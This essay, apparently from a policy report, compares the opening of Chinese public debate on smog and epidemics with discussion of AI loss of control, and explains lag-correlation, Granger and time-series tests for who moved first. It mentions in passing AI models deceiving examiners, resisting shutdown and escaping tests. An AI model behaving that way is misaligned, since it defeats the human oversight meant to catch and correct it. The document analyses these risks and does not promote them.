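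NASA Earthdata's *Crazy bad air* reports that within two days of Pan's appeal, a vice minister of the environment conceded that Beijing relied on a "limited" measurement system. Beijing began releasing trial data in January 2012, but only from a single station across town from the embassy, so its readings could not be compared directly with the embassy's. In March the State Council announced national rules that included PM2.5 for the first time.

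The public clearly spoke out before the government acted. Caixin's *China Goes to War on PM2.5* (2012) concluded that public calls had swayed the government, and a Xinhua headline called the new standard a positive response to an online campaign. But regulators can rarely write a national standard in four months, so some of them had probably wanted one already. If so, the campaign helped them win an argument inside the government.

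The campaigners also made it easy for officials to agree with them. In *Microblogging-Based Civic Participation on Environment in China*, Fedorenko and Sun (2015) interviewed participants, analyzed how they presented the issue, and concluded that linking pollution to health while expressing appreciation for the government's efforts was critical to the campaign's success. Zeng Yi took a similar approach when he defended the AI pause letter.

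The government accepted the measurement but still objected to foreigners publicizing it. In June 2012, Vice Minister Wu Xiaoqing told reporters that embassies publishing air data were violating diplomatic conventions and Chinese law, according to Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site.

### January 2013 and the effect of published data

By December 31, 2012, the environment ministry was ready to publish real-time readings from 74 major cities. In January several days of severe smog followed. The effect on public attention was large, and Barwick and colleagues measured it in several ways:

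- The *People's Daily* mentioned smog on about two days a month in 2012 and 16 days a month in 2013.
- An index of searches for "smog" on Baidu, China's main search engine, rose from 175 in December 2012 to 4,400 in January 2013.
- Sales of air purifiers in 50 cities went from 11,000 a month in 2012 to more than 25,000 a month after the program began.

The smog itself would have made people search for the word, so these national figures cannot isolate the effect of the government's decision. A change in national policy could also explain why the *People's Daily* wrote more about smog. But the ministry added cities in three waves, ordered mostly by administrative rank and by lists it had drawn up years earlier. Barwick and colleagues could therefore check whether attention to a city increased when its monitors started working.

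Within a year of a city's start date, *People's Daily* mentions of that city in articles about smog had risen by 60 percent of a standard deviation, a measure of how much mentions normally vary. Local searches for "smog" rose by 75 percent of a standard deviation. Neither had been rising beforehand. This is unusually good evidence that an official decision increased public discussion, because a national political shift or a single bad winter would not have produced increases timed to each city's start date.

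The decision gave people pollution data as well as permission to discuss the problem. Private developers could display the ministry's data in mobile apps, so anyone with a smartphone could compare an official reading with the view from the window. A speech that endorses a phrase, such as Xi's on loss of control, doesn't give people similar data to check.

The Chinese term for "smog" (雾霾, *wumai*) mostly meant dense fog when the *People's Daily* used it before 2013. Someone counting the word alone would have mistaken some of those weather reports for early coverage of pollution.

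### How far the smog debate went

As coverage of smog grew, the Party's newspaper still limited which arguments it printed. In *Propaganda innovation and resilient governance*, Xu and Sun read 92 smog-related items that the *People's Daily* published in 2013. (Barwick and colleagues arrived at a higher number because they counted every day on which any article used the word.) The newspaper printed plenty of facts about particle levels, health precautions and new policies. It relied on officials, state researchers and government reports, and cited no environmental groups. It presented smog as a stage that every industrial country goes through and spread the blame among local governments, factories and consumers, which kept criticism away from the central government.

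The *People's Daily* was somewhat bolder on Weibo. *Exploring Environmental Health on Weibo* (Yang, Wendorf Muhamad and Yang, 2019) examined 407 posts about haze from three news organizations over six months, 254 of them from the *People's Daily*. In one, the newspaper wrote that people needed to rethink rapid economic growth if it meant sacrificing the environment. It was disagreeing with a central policy and accepting slower growth. On AI, by contrast, officials and advisers have mostly treated slower development as a danger in itself.

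Before Li Keqiang declared a "war on pollution," the State Council had issued an action plan in September 2013 with targets for reducing PM2.5, and newspapers had been covering smog heavily for more than a year. Li's phrase seems to have affected how journalists wrote about pollution more than whether they wrote about it. *Setting the agenda on air pollution*, a dissertation at the University of Texas at Austin, analyzed 1,147 items from four news outlets and 4,045 from Weibo, covering 2011 to 2015. In the first two years, most news stories were about publicity and trust in the government. After 2013, the main themes were science and the war on pollution.

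The dissertation also found that coverage in the *People's Daily* tended to change before coverage in local and commercial outlets, as one would expect if editors take cues from it. But the concerns of ordinary Weibo users changed independently of both the traditional media and other Weibo accounts. *Agenda-setting on traditional vs social media* (2019) similarly found no significant correlation between how the *People's Daily* and Weibo users ranked different aspects of haze. Official cues therefore seem to have influenced newspapers much more than they influenced what the public worried about.

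### The removal of "Under the Dome"

Chai Jing, a former state television reporter, paid for her own documentary about air pollution, "Under the Dome," and released it online on February 28, 2015. It received more than 200 million views in less than a week, according to the Wilson Center (2015), an American research institute. Those views are clicks, as Senses of Cinema (2015) points out, so the number of viewers was smaller, and many of them may not have watched all 104 minutes. The audience was still probably at least in the tens of millions.

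The film had strong official support before the Party's propaganda officials intervened. State media promoted it, and the new environment minister, Chen Jining, compared it to *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book that energized the American environmental movement.

China Digital Times' *Minitrue* (2015) contains two leaked orders dated March 3, though the site cautions that such dates may be inexact. In the first, Shanghai officials relayed a notice from the Central Propaganda Department telling all media to stop covering the film and its creator. The second, from Beijing's internet management office, gave websites until 9 p.m. to remove related reports from their home pages and apps. Wong (2015) reported in the New York Times that major video sites deleted the film itself on March 6 on the propaganda department's orders.

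Several factors may have contributed to the film's removal. The Shanghai notice refers to the annual meetings of the legislature and its advisory body, which were about to begin and were where the department wanted media attention. This explains the timing, but not why the film stayed off Chinese sites after the meetings ended. A commentator quoted by Dialogue Earth suggested that Chai had angered large state enterprises. Pollution Solutions Online's *Why is China Censoring this Pollution Documentary?* notes that many viewers had begun to criticize the central government. Researchers at the University of Hong Kong found that each deleted Weibo post contained at least one of six terms. These included "smog" and "air" as well as CNPC, the initials of the state oil company, so the list does not show which subject bothered the censors most.

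A minister's praise protected the film for less than a week. The environment ministry can make a subject respectable, but it does not control the propaganda department. Scientists who cite a technical committee on AI, or even a minister, could have as little protection.

The censors removed a film and restricted discussion of it, but they did not ban the subject of smog. Xu and Sun's study examined 57 posts about smog by ordinary users, which one researcher collected two winters later from his 815 WeChat contacts and the 86 public accounts he followed. Censors had removed 10 of them. One person's feed is a small and unrepresentative sample, but it suggests what censors would tolerate. Censors left up a long post blaming smog on gaps in the government's regulation of industry, as well as jokes, and photographs taken by worried mothers. They deleted a post that compared Chinese people unfavorably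 with foreigners who protest or sue polluters, and another containing interviews with lawyers who were suing the government.

Users could say that the government had failed, as long as they did not encourage others to act together. Pressure for debate may also have eased because the air improved. Between 2013 and 2017, PM2.5 fell by more than 37 percent in the region around Beijing, according to research cited by Barwick and colleagues.

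### SARS, HIV/AIDS and Covid-19

Public health debates have usually opened after someone outside the leadership exposed a problem that officials were hiding or playing down.

SARS appeared in southern China in late 2002, and officials concealed how far it had spread. In April 2003 Jiang Yanyong, a military surgeon in Beijing, wrote to Chinese and Hong Kong broadcasters that hospitals had far more cases than the health minister had admitted. *Time* magazine published his account. On April 20 the leadership dismissed the minister and Beijing's mayor, and the city's official number of confirmed cases rose from 37 to 339. Chinese newspapers could cover the epidemic fully only after the leadership decided to allow it.

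A comparison summarized by Yang and colleagues found that Chinese and American newspapers used the same main themes in their coverage, but American papers put more emphasis on conflict. Jiang's standing did not last. In 2004 the military detained him for several weeks after he asked leaders to reconsider their verdict on the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

**HIV/AIDS.** In the 1990s, unsafe commercial blood collection infected large numbers of villagers, especially in Henan Province. The retired doctor Gao Yaojie and a few journalists publicized the epidemic for years while local officials tried to stop them. On December 1, 2003, Premier Wen Jiabao shook hands with AIDS patients at a Beijing hospital, in front of cameras. Wen's gesture, which again came after activists had raised the issue, made treatment and discrimination safer to discuss, but responsibility for the blood trade remained sensitive.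 In 2007 local officials confined Gao to her home to keep her from collecting an award in the United States, and relented only after foreign criticism.

Yang and colleagues also describe a study of AIDS reporting by Xinhua and the Associated Press. AP stories portrayed the Chinese government as dishonest, abusive or incompetent, while Xinhua's defended the government and stressed its progress. The study compares the two agencies, not coverage before and after Wen's visit, so it shows how Chinese reporting was limited but not how his handshake affected that reporting.

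On December 30, 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues about a SARS-like illness, later named Covid-19. Police reprimanded him a few days later for spreading false statements. On January 20, 2020, Zhong Nanshan, a respiratory specialist famous for his work on SARS, confirmed on state television that the virus was spreading between people. Xi's first public instructions on the outbreak came out the same day. The leadership allowed a clear public warning about three weeks after doctors had spoken up.

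Some Chinese journalists then investigated the early cover-up quite freely. After Li died of the virus on February 7, Weibo users mourned him and demanded freedom of speech, and censors deleted many of the demands. In December 2020 a court sentenced Zhang Zhan, who had filmed in Wuhan, to four years in prison. Official and commercial outlets still published a huge amount of news. Wang and Shi (2022) collected 350,059 Weibo posts about the pandemic from 3,883 news sources between December 2019 and April 2020. That total does not show who could criticize the government, because coverage could grow while censors removed the parts they disliked.

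Zhong took part in several of these debates, and had also warned that haze was more carcinogenic than cigarette smoke. A trusted expert can make a warning easier for leaders to accept, and Andrew Yao or Gao Wen might do so for AI. But Li was reprimanded for a correct warning he gave three weeks before Zhong's announcement.

### Comparing these cases with AI loss of control

Visible harm is the most obvious difference. Chinese people could see smog, and epidemics filled hospitals, so people experienced the damage whether or not a newspaper explained it. AI systems escaping human control have caused no comparable harm in China, and the best-known incidents happened at American companies.

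Still, people sometimes don't recognize a harm until someone measures it. For years, people in Beijing mistook polluted air for fog. If Chinese regulators published tests showing how often each model deceived its examiners or resisted being shut down, journalists would have data more like the PM2.5 readings. But readers would not experience a failed test as directly as an illness in the family, so they would have to trust an expert's account of why the result matters.

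The earlier debates were useful to central leaders because **the blame fell on local officials**. Local environmental bureaus had collected the old pollution data, and researchers found widespread manipulation in it. Under the new system, the ministry received readings directly, so both residents and ministers in Beijing could use them against a mayor. In the epidemics, too, the leadership could dismiss local officials and present itself as solving the problem.

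AI companies answer much more directly than polluting factories do to national regulators, who clear their models for release, so a serious failure would raise questions about those regulators too. Leaders might blame the company, but some of these companies are central to the leaders' plans for competing with the United States. In that respect, they are more like the state oil company that Chai criticized than a polluting factory protected by a mayor.

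Organized citizens pushed the government to measure PM2.5, and some collected data themselves when it would not. Discussion of AI loss of control has come mainly from scientists, think tanks and company researchers, many of whom advise the government. They have better access to officials than the environmental activists did, but cannot easily show that millions of people are demanding change. But they give censors less to worry about, because most of what censors removed in the smog and Covid-19 debates criticized the authorities or encouraged people to act, and papers on the theoretical risks of superintelligence rarely do either.

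The American embassy embarrassed Chinese officials by publishing air-quality data they lacked or withheld, and the Chinese government eventually collected the same data itself. Nobody argued that measuring its air would make China fall behind the United States. American companies also provide much of the evidence about AI loss of control, but they are building the systems that Chinese leaders want to match. A Chinese writer who uses that evidence to argue for slowing down can therefore seem to be helping a competitor.

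The earlier cases are therefore a weak guide to how a debate on AI might begin. AI has no equivalent of a daily pollution reading, no obvious local official to blame and no large group of citizens demanding action, and American AI development makes restraint harder to defend. The cases are more useful for judging how such a debate might narrow. Writers have been able to discuss human extinction from AI in general terms for years, but an accident caused by a major Chinese company's model would be a harder test of what they can discuss, because the people harmed could name a powerful domestic institution and ask who had approved its product.

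## Measuring whether discussion followed or came first

The environment ministry started smog monitors in different cities at different times, which let Barwick and colleagues show that an official decision increased discussion of smog. A speech by Xi reaches every city on the same day, so anyone studying AI loss of control has to compare weeks instead of cities. They would need to count official statements and everyone else's writing separately for each week, then test which changes first.

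### Sources and what they leave out

| Source | What it is good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| *People's Daily* archive | Dating an official phrase and counting how often editors repeat it | Internal instructions, and arguments the editors chose not to print |
| Chinese journal databases | Scholars' arguments, with names and institutions | Papers still under review and most work published abroad |
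| WeChat | Long articles by researchers, companies and media | Private chats, and articles that disappeared before anyone collected them |
| Weibo | Fast reactions from ordinary users | Deleted posts and people who read without posting |
| Baidu search index | Attention, including from people who never post | Why people searched and what they concluded |

Speeches and articles can have more than one relevant date. Xi's January 2026 speech did not appear in full until June, so researchers would have to run the analysis with both dates. A journal article can appear a year after its author wrote it, so researchers who use the publication date might conclude that a speech prompted an article that was already finished.

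Keyword counts can also mislead. A rise in Baidu searches for *shikong* (loss of control) might come from a video of a car crash. An old slogan can be mistaken for a new one. After Xi's Shanghai speech, some foreign newspapers reported that he had endorsed open-source AI models. ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from an Australian research institute, traces his actual phrase, "open source and openness" (开源开放), to the 2017 AI plan, where it seems to refer to sharing more broadly. Anyone counting the phrase in July 2026 would need to account for this earlier use.

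Deleted posts are a more serious problem, because censors may change what they delete at the same moment as leaders change what they say. Researchers can only count what survives:

posts counted = posts written × (1 − share deleted)

Suppose people write 100 posts a week about runaway AI both before and after an official statement, but the statement leads censors to delete only a tenth of the posts instead of half. A researcher who counts the remaining posts will find 50 a week before the statement and 90 a week after it. Discussion will seem to have risen by 80 percent, although people wrote no more than before.

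The date of collection adds another bias. If someone downloads three years of posts today, last week's will be almost complete, but censors will have had three years to remove the oldest. Discussion then appears to grow even if people posted at a constant rate. Researchers can avoid this by saving posts as they appear and checking later which ones are gone, but they can't do this for past periods.

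The share of posts deleted probably varies by subject. The known deletions about AI concern Chinese products, such as self-driving cars that crashed, so counts of general writing about superintelligence may be fairly complete. Counts of posts about a serious Chinese accident would be much less complete. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* suggests that after a major security incident China would respond as it did to Covid-19, closing itself off instead of sharing what happened. Censorship tools also change. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) describes new Chinese surveillance and censorship technology in the month of Xi's speech.

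### Three tests of who moved first

Let Xₜ be the number of official items about AI loss of control in week t, and Yₜ the number of articles by everyone else.

**Correlation at different time lags** compares official items in one week with other articles k weeks later:

r(k) = Σ(Xₜ − X̄)(Yₜ₊ₖ − Ȳ) ÷ √[Σ(Xₜ − X̄)² × Σ(Yₜ₊ₖ − Ȳ)²]

X̄ and Ȳ are the averages over the weeks compared. The correlation r is 1 if the two series rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. If r is highest when k is 1, discussion tends to follow official items by a week, and if it is highest when k is −1, discussion tends to come a week earlier. Two series that both grow for years will correlate at almost any lag, so researchers often use weekly changes instead of totals.

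**A Granger test**, named after the economist Clive Granger, asks whether one series helps to predict the other. The researcher first predicts this week's articles from last week's articles, and then adds last week's official items:

1. Yₜ = a + bYₜ₋₁ + eₜ
2. Yₜ = a + bYₜ₋₁ + cXₜ₋₁ + eₜ

The letters a, b and c stand for numbers that the researcher estimates from the data, and eₜ is the error in each week's prediction. Squaring the errors and adding them up gives a total for each equation, RSS₁ and RSS₂. If official items help, RSS₂ is much smaller:

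F = (RSS₁ − RSS₂) ÷ [RSS₂ ÷ (n − 3)]

Here n is the number of weeks, and 3 is the number of values the second equation estimates. A large F means the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. The researcher then swaps the series to see whether articles predict official items. Saying that X "Granger-causes" Y means only that X helps to predict Y.

**An interrupted time series** looks for a break at the date of a particular cue, T:

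Yₜ = a + bt + cDₜ + d(t − T)Dₜ + eₜ

Dₜ is 0 up to the week of the cue and 1 afterward. The number b is the trend before the cue, c is the jump after it, and d is the change in the trend. The researcher then repeats the calculation for placebo dates, on which no cue appeared. If many of those dates also show a jump as large as c, the jump after the real cue is weak evidence that the cue had an effect.

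Placebo dates need to be chosen carefully because officials do not speak about AI at random times. Xi spoke at WAIC, when Chinese newspapers write about AI anyway, and TC260 releases its frameworks during the September cybersecurity week. The fairest comparison for Xi's speech is therefore the opening week of earlier WAICs rather than an ordinary week.

### A worked example with invented numbers

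The numbers in this example are made up. In week 3, an AI system abroad escapes from a test. Chinese officials take about a week to respond, and a regulator issues a formal warning in week 4. Magazine writers ignore the regulator and respond to the accident itself, but they need two weeks to finish an article.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
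| Foreign reports | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Official items | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Magazine articles | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A researcher who looks only at the last two rows will probably attribute the discussion to the regulator. The correlation between articles and official items is −0.23 when the articles come a week earlier, 0.29 in the same week, and 0.97 when the articles come a week later.

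The Granger test gives the same result. Predicting articles from the previous week's articles leaves a total squared error of 135, and adding the previous week's official items cuts it to 8.8. With nine weeks to predict, F is about 86, well above the 5.99 needed to pass the usual 5 percent threshold. In the other direction F is about 0.5, so articles do not help to predict official items.

Ten weeks are too few to fit trends, so for the third test the researcher can compare the average of the two weeks after a date with the average of the two weeks ending on it. For the regulator's warning in week 4, the average rises from 4 to 13, an increase of 9. The same calculation for the six placebo dates from week 2 to week 8 gives 0, 6, −3, −9, −3 and 0, so the real date has the largest increase.

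All three tests point to the warning as the cause, although it had no effect. The researcher can see the mistake after adding the foreign reports. Weekly articles equal exactly 4 plus twice the number of foreign reports two weeks earlier, leaving no error for official items to explain. Real data would never fit this neatly, but the same principle applies.

Data from a second foreign accident would also help. If one occurred in week 13 and magazines again printed 16 articles and then 10, the jump would still be 9, even though officials had published nothing unusual.

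The same error can also make discussion appear to influence leaders. If the magazine writers had needed only a day, their articles would have come before the official warning. Something like this may have happened in the spring of 2023, when Chinese coverage of the pause letter came before the Politburo's remark on general AI. Websites can publish sooner than the Politburo can meet, so the order does not show that the coverage influenced the remark.

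### Lead-and-lag studies on other subjects

Researchers have run similar tests on Chinese media coverage of accidents, pollution and epidemics. Their results conflict.

In several studies, public discussion came first. *Agenda setting and micro-blog use* compares microblog messages with mainstream press reports from the nine days after a bullet train crash on July 23, 2011, and concludes that online media played a decisive role in setting the press's agenda. *Agenda dynamics on social media during COVID-19 pandemic* covers Weibo posts from January to July 2020. It maps the issues that the public, the media and the government connected, using a program that learns which words occur in similar contexts, and then applies Granger tests. The public's agenda influenced both the government's and the media's, and the government's agenda also influenced the media's.

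*A Quantitative Analysis of the Relationship Between the Public and News Media*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, is the broadest of these studies. It uses the Baidu index to track public and media attention to 160 trending events from 2011 to 2018. Influence ran both ways, but the public led the news media for most events. The choice of events may have favored this result, since an event that interested only officials would probably never have trended.

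Two studies found a larger role for officials. One, the dissertation *Setting the agenda on air pollution*, found that the *People's Daily* led other outlets but not ordinary Weibo users. Traditional media did influence verified individuals, and the opinion leaders on Weibo were mostly business leaders and celebrities. Experts who write about AI under their own names may resemble those verified users more than the anonymous public.

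In *Agenda Setting between the Public and Government on Weibo*, Yu (2023) compared 900 posts by Shanghai's government with 817 by ordinary users during the city's lockdown from March 12 to June 1, 2022, sorting them into 11 topics. On government policy, the city influenced the public but not the reverse, while on the economy each influenced the other. The public posted most about daily life and neighborhood management, and the government focused on case numbers.

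Yu sampled ten public posts a day, so the study measures which topics people emphasized, not how much they wrote. The sample also excludes posts that censors had already removed. If those were the angriest, the public may look more receptive to the government's topics than it was.

*A longitudinal analysis of the dynamic agenda setting process*, which covers 12 issues on Weibo from October 2013 to October 2014, may be the study most relevant to AI. It separates an "information elite" from ordinary posters. The two groups ranked the issues very similarly overall, but the elite could lead ordinary posters on "unobtrusive" issues, which people do not experience for themselves. Most Chinese people have never seen an AI system resist being shut down, so they depend on others to tell them about it, and these could be scientists or foreign newspapers as easily as Party officials.

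The conflicting results are partly compatible, because people do not need the government to tell them that a train has crashed, but they usually learn about a policy from the government. Influence may also differ between crises and ordinary times, so Wang (2016), in *Who sets the news agenda on “Chinese Twitter”?*, analyzed crisis and non-crisis news separately.

Neither these studies nor the available counts of writing about AI risk test whether Chinese discussion of AI loss of control follows official statements.

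### Counts of papers, readers and safety tests

The most useful count is still in *The State of AI Safety in China*, which found that Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose from an average of six a month over seven months to nearly 15 over the next six. Concordia AI divided the two periods at October 2023 because it had published its previous edition then. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative came out the same month, which makes the rise look like a response to him. Two averages also cannot distinguish a jump from steady growth. If Chinese researchers had published about two papers in the first month and 1.4 more in each month after that, the averages would still be about six and 15, with no break in October. An interrupted time series would need the monthly figures.

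Changing a definition can also change a count. The number of key Chinese research groups fell from 13 to 11 between the two editions because Concordia AI had raised its standard for inclusion to three safety papers published in the past year. A reader who saw only the number of groups would conclude that interest was falling, although the number of papers rose.

Funding is another rival explanation. In 2024 the National Natural Science Foundation of China invited applications for its first projects on value alignment. Grants like these would produce papers a year or more later, so a test covering only the first few weeks after a speech would miss them. According to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, the Shanghai AI Laboratory accounts for roughly one in ten papers in Concordia AI's database. A hiring decision at this state-backed laboratory could therefore noticeably change the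 national total.

Concordia AI released a 2026 edition of its report on July 14, three days before Xi's Shanghai speech. The report can serve as a baseline for measuring the speech's effect, but it cannot show that effect.

CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that Chinese researchers published 812 papers on "responsible AI" in 2025, compared with 394 from the United States, which had led the year before. But responsible AI is a much wider subject than loss of control. The annual total also doesn't show how many papers came out before or after the Politburo session of April 2025 or TC260's Framework 2.0 that September.

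Surveys could measure what people think rather than what they publish, if someone asked the same question repeatedly. In March 2024 The Paper, a state-backed news outlet, found that 63 percent of its respondents agreed AI's continued development might lead to loss of control. In Corvino and Li's student survey a month later, only 17.3 percent saw AI as an eventual threat to the human race. The Paper's sample was also unrepresentative, and its respondents may have understood "loss of control" as something much milder than a threat to humanity. Concern probably did not collapse between the two surveys, although comparing them as a trend would suggest it did.

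One case from 2026 has figures for how far official warnings spread. China's Ministry of State Security and its national computer emergency center warned about AI agents such as OpenClaw, which users nickname "the lobster". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that after the ministry's warning, the topic "safe lobster farming manual" passed a million views on the social network RedNote. WeChat users forwarded a *People's Daily* report on the emergency center's warning more than 100,000 times. The discussion seems to have followed the warnings, although many people were presumably interested because they already used such agents. They were also learning how to install a program safely, which has little to do with extreme risk.

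Researchers could also count what companies do. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. The firm found a published safety result for 31 of them, and only nine of those had a result available at or before launch. Companies may have run other tests privately. Since every release has a date, the same data could show whether companies disclosed more after a particular cue. The reported totals combine all the years, but they are too low for any cue to have had a large effect on disclosure.

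### The AI cases side by side

Without a direct test, the best available method is to compare the dates and content of each cue with those of the discussion. The last column of the table gives a judgment for each cue. "Ahead" means that discussion came before the cue and did not depend on it, "followed" means that the cue changed what people wrote, and "same event" means that something else prompted both.

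| Cue | Date | Discussion before | Change after | Rival cause | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Council plan: "safe, reliable and controllable" | July 2017 | Articles and posts on superintelligence since 2014 | No visible rise in warnings | AlphaGo | Ahead |
| Xi repeats the phrase to the Politburo | October 2018 | Scientists debate strong AI | Fears of machines become less common on Zhihu | Worry about foreign technology | Ahead |
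| Ethical norms: "always under human control" | September 2021 | Gao and Huang's paper on an intelligence explosion | Little before ChatGPT | Privacy and bias | Ahead |
| Politburo mentions general AI | April 2023 | Newspapers argue over the pause letter | Longer interviews that do not cite the Politburo | ChatGPT, pause letter | Same event |
| National Security Commission mentions AI | May 2023 | Zeng Yi and others back a pause | Zeng writes openly about extinction | Extinction statement | Same event |
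| Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative | October 2023 | Chinese scientists sign warnings of extinction | Officials repeat "human control"; experts write in Party newspapers | Bletchley summit, more large models | Ahead, then followed |
| Third Plenum Decision | July 2024 | Yao warns of elimination at WAIC | Economists take up AI *anquan*; institutes compete | Seoul commitments | Ahead, then followed |
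| Framework 1.0 | September 2024 | Warnings at WAIC and in international statements | Technical standards | Foreign safety rules | Ahead |
| Politburo: "unprecedented risks" | April 2025 | Lu Chuanying writes about existential risk | Zheng Nanning warns of loss of control | DeepSeek's success | Ahead, narrowly |
| Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | Academic work on catastrophic risk | Commentaries on human survival on the regulator's website | Reasoning and open models | Followed |
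| *Qiushi* prints Xi's January speech | June 2026 | Regulators already use "loss of control" | Hard to separate from July | AI agents | Ahead |
| Xi's speech at WAIC | July 2026 | Yao and others warn of AI-driven attacks | Many repetitions, few new arguments | The conference itself, Hugging Face break-in | Followed, mostly in wording |
| Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Regulator warns about escaped models | Television items on agents and compliance | Hugging Face break-in | Same event |
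| Foreign Ministry on AI "getting out of control" | September 2026 | American calls to slow down | Editorials attack Amodei; others discuss the risk | Amodei's essay | Same event |

In every row, people outside the leadership discussed the main idea before the official cue, but how long before varies. Huang Tiejun was years ahead of Xi's Initiative, while Lu Chuanying was only weeks ahead of the April 2025 Politburo session. Lu's essay could also have been a response to either of two earlier developments. One of China's top seven officials had already warned at Davos against unchecked AI competition, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment also notes that China began to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

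Some dates in the table are later than the first cue that specialists saw. In February 2024, TC260 finalized a standard that named deception and self-replication as long-term AI risks, though it required no specific measures against them. A researcher who tested only the September 2024 date, when Framework 1.0 appeared, might mistake seven months of responses to the standard for discussion that came before any cue.

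The clearest changes after an official cue are in who repeated an idea and where they published it. In November and December 2023, soon after Xi announced his Initiative, Gao Wen wrote two articles on AI for newspapers under the Central Party School and the Party's Publicity Department. He warned that AGI could lead to the "extinction of humanity", according to Concordia AI. Gao had made much the same argument in 2021, so he did not get the idea from Xi, but he was now presenting it to Party officials. Zheng Nanning, who lectured the Politburo in April 2025, warned of loss of control that July, as Concordia AI reported. Both men's warnings would barely change a count of articles, but they may matter more than a thousand Weibo posts to a government that relies on such experts.

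Foreign events explain the spring of 2023 and September 2026 best. In both periods, Americans published a warning that required a response, and Chinese officials and newspapers answered within days or weeks. No single foreign event explains the 2021 norms or the Third Plenum.

July 2026 is the hardest case in which to tell from weekly counts what prompted discussion, because Hugging Face's disclosure, Xi's speech and OpenAI's finding about its agents all came within five days. Daily counts would help, especially if researchers coded articles about the American incident separately from articles that quoted Xi.
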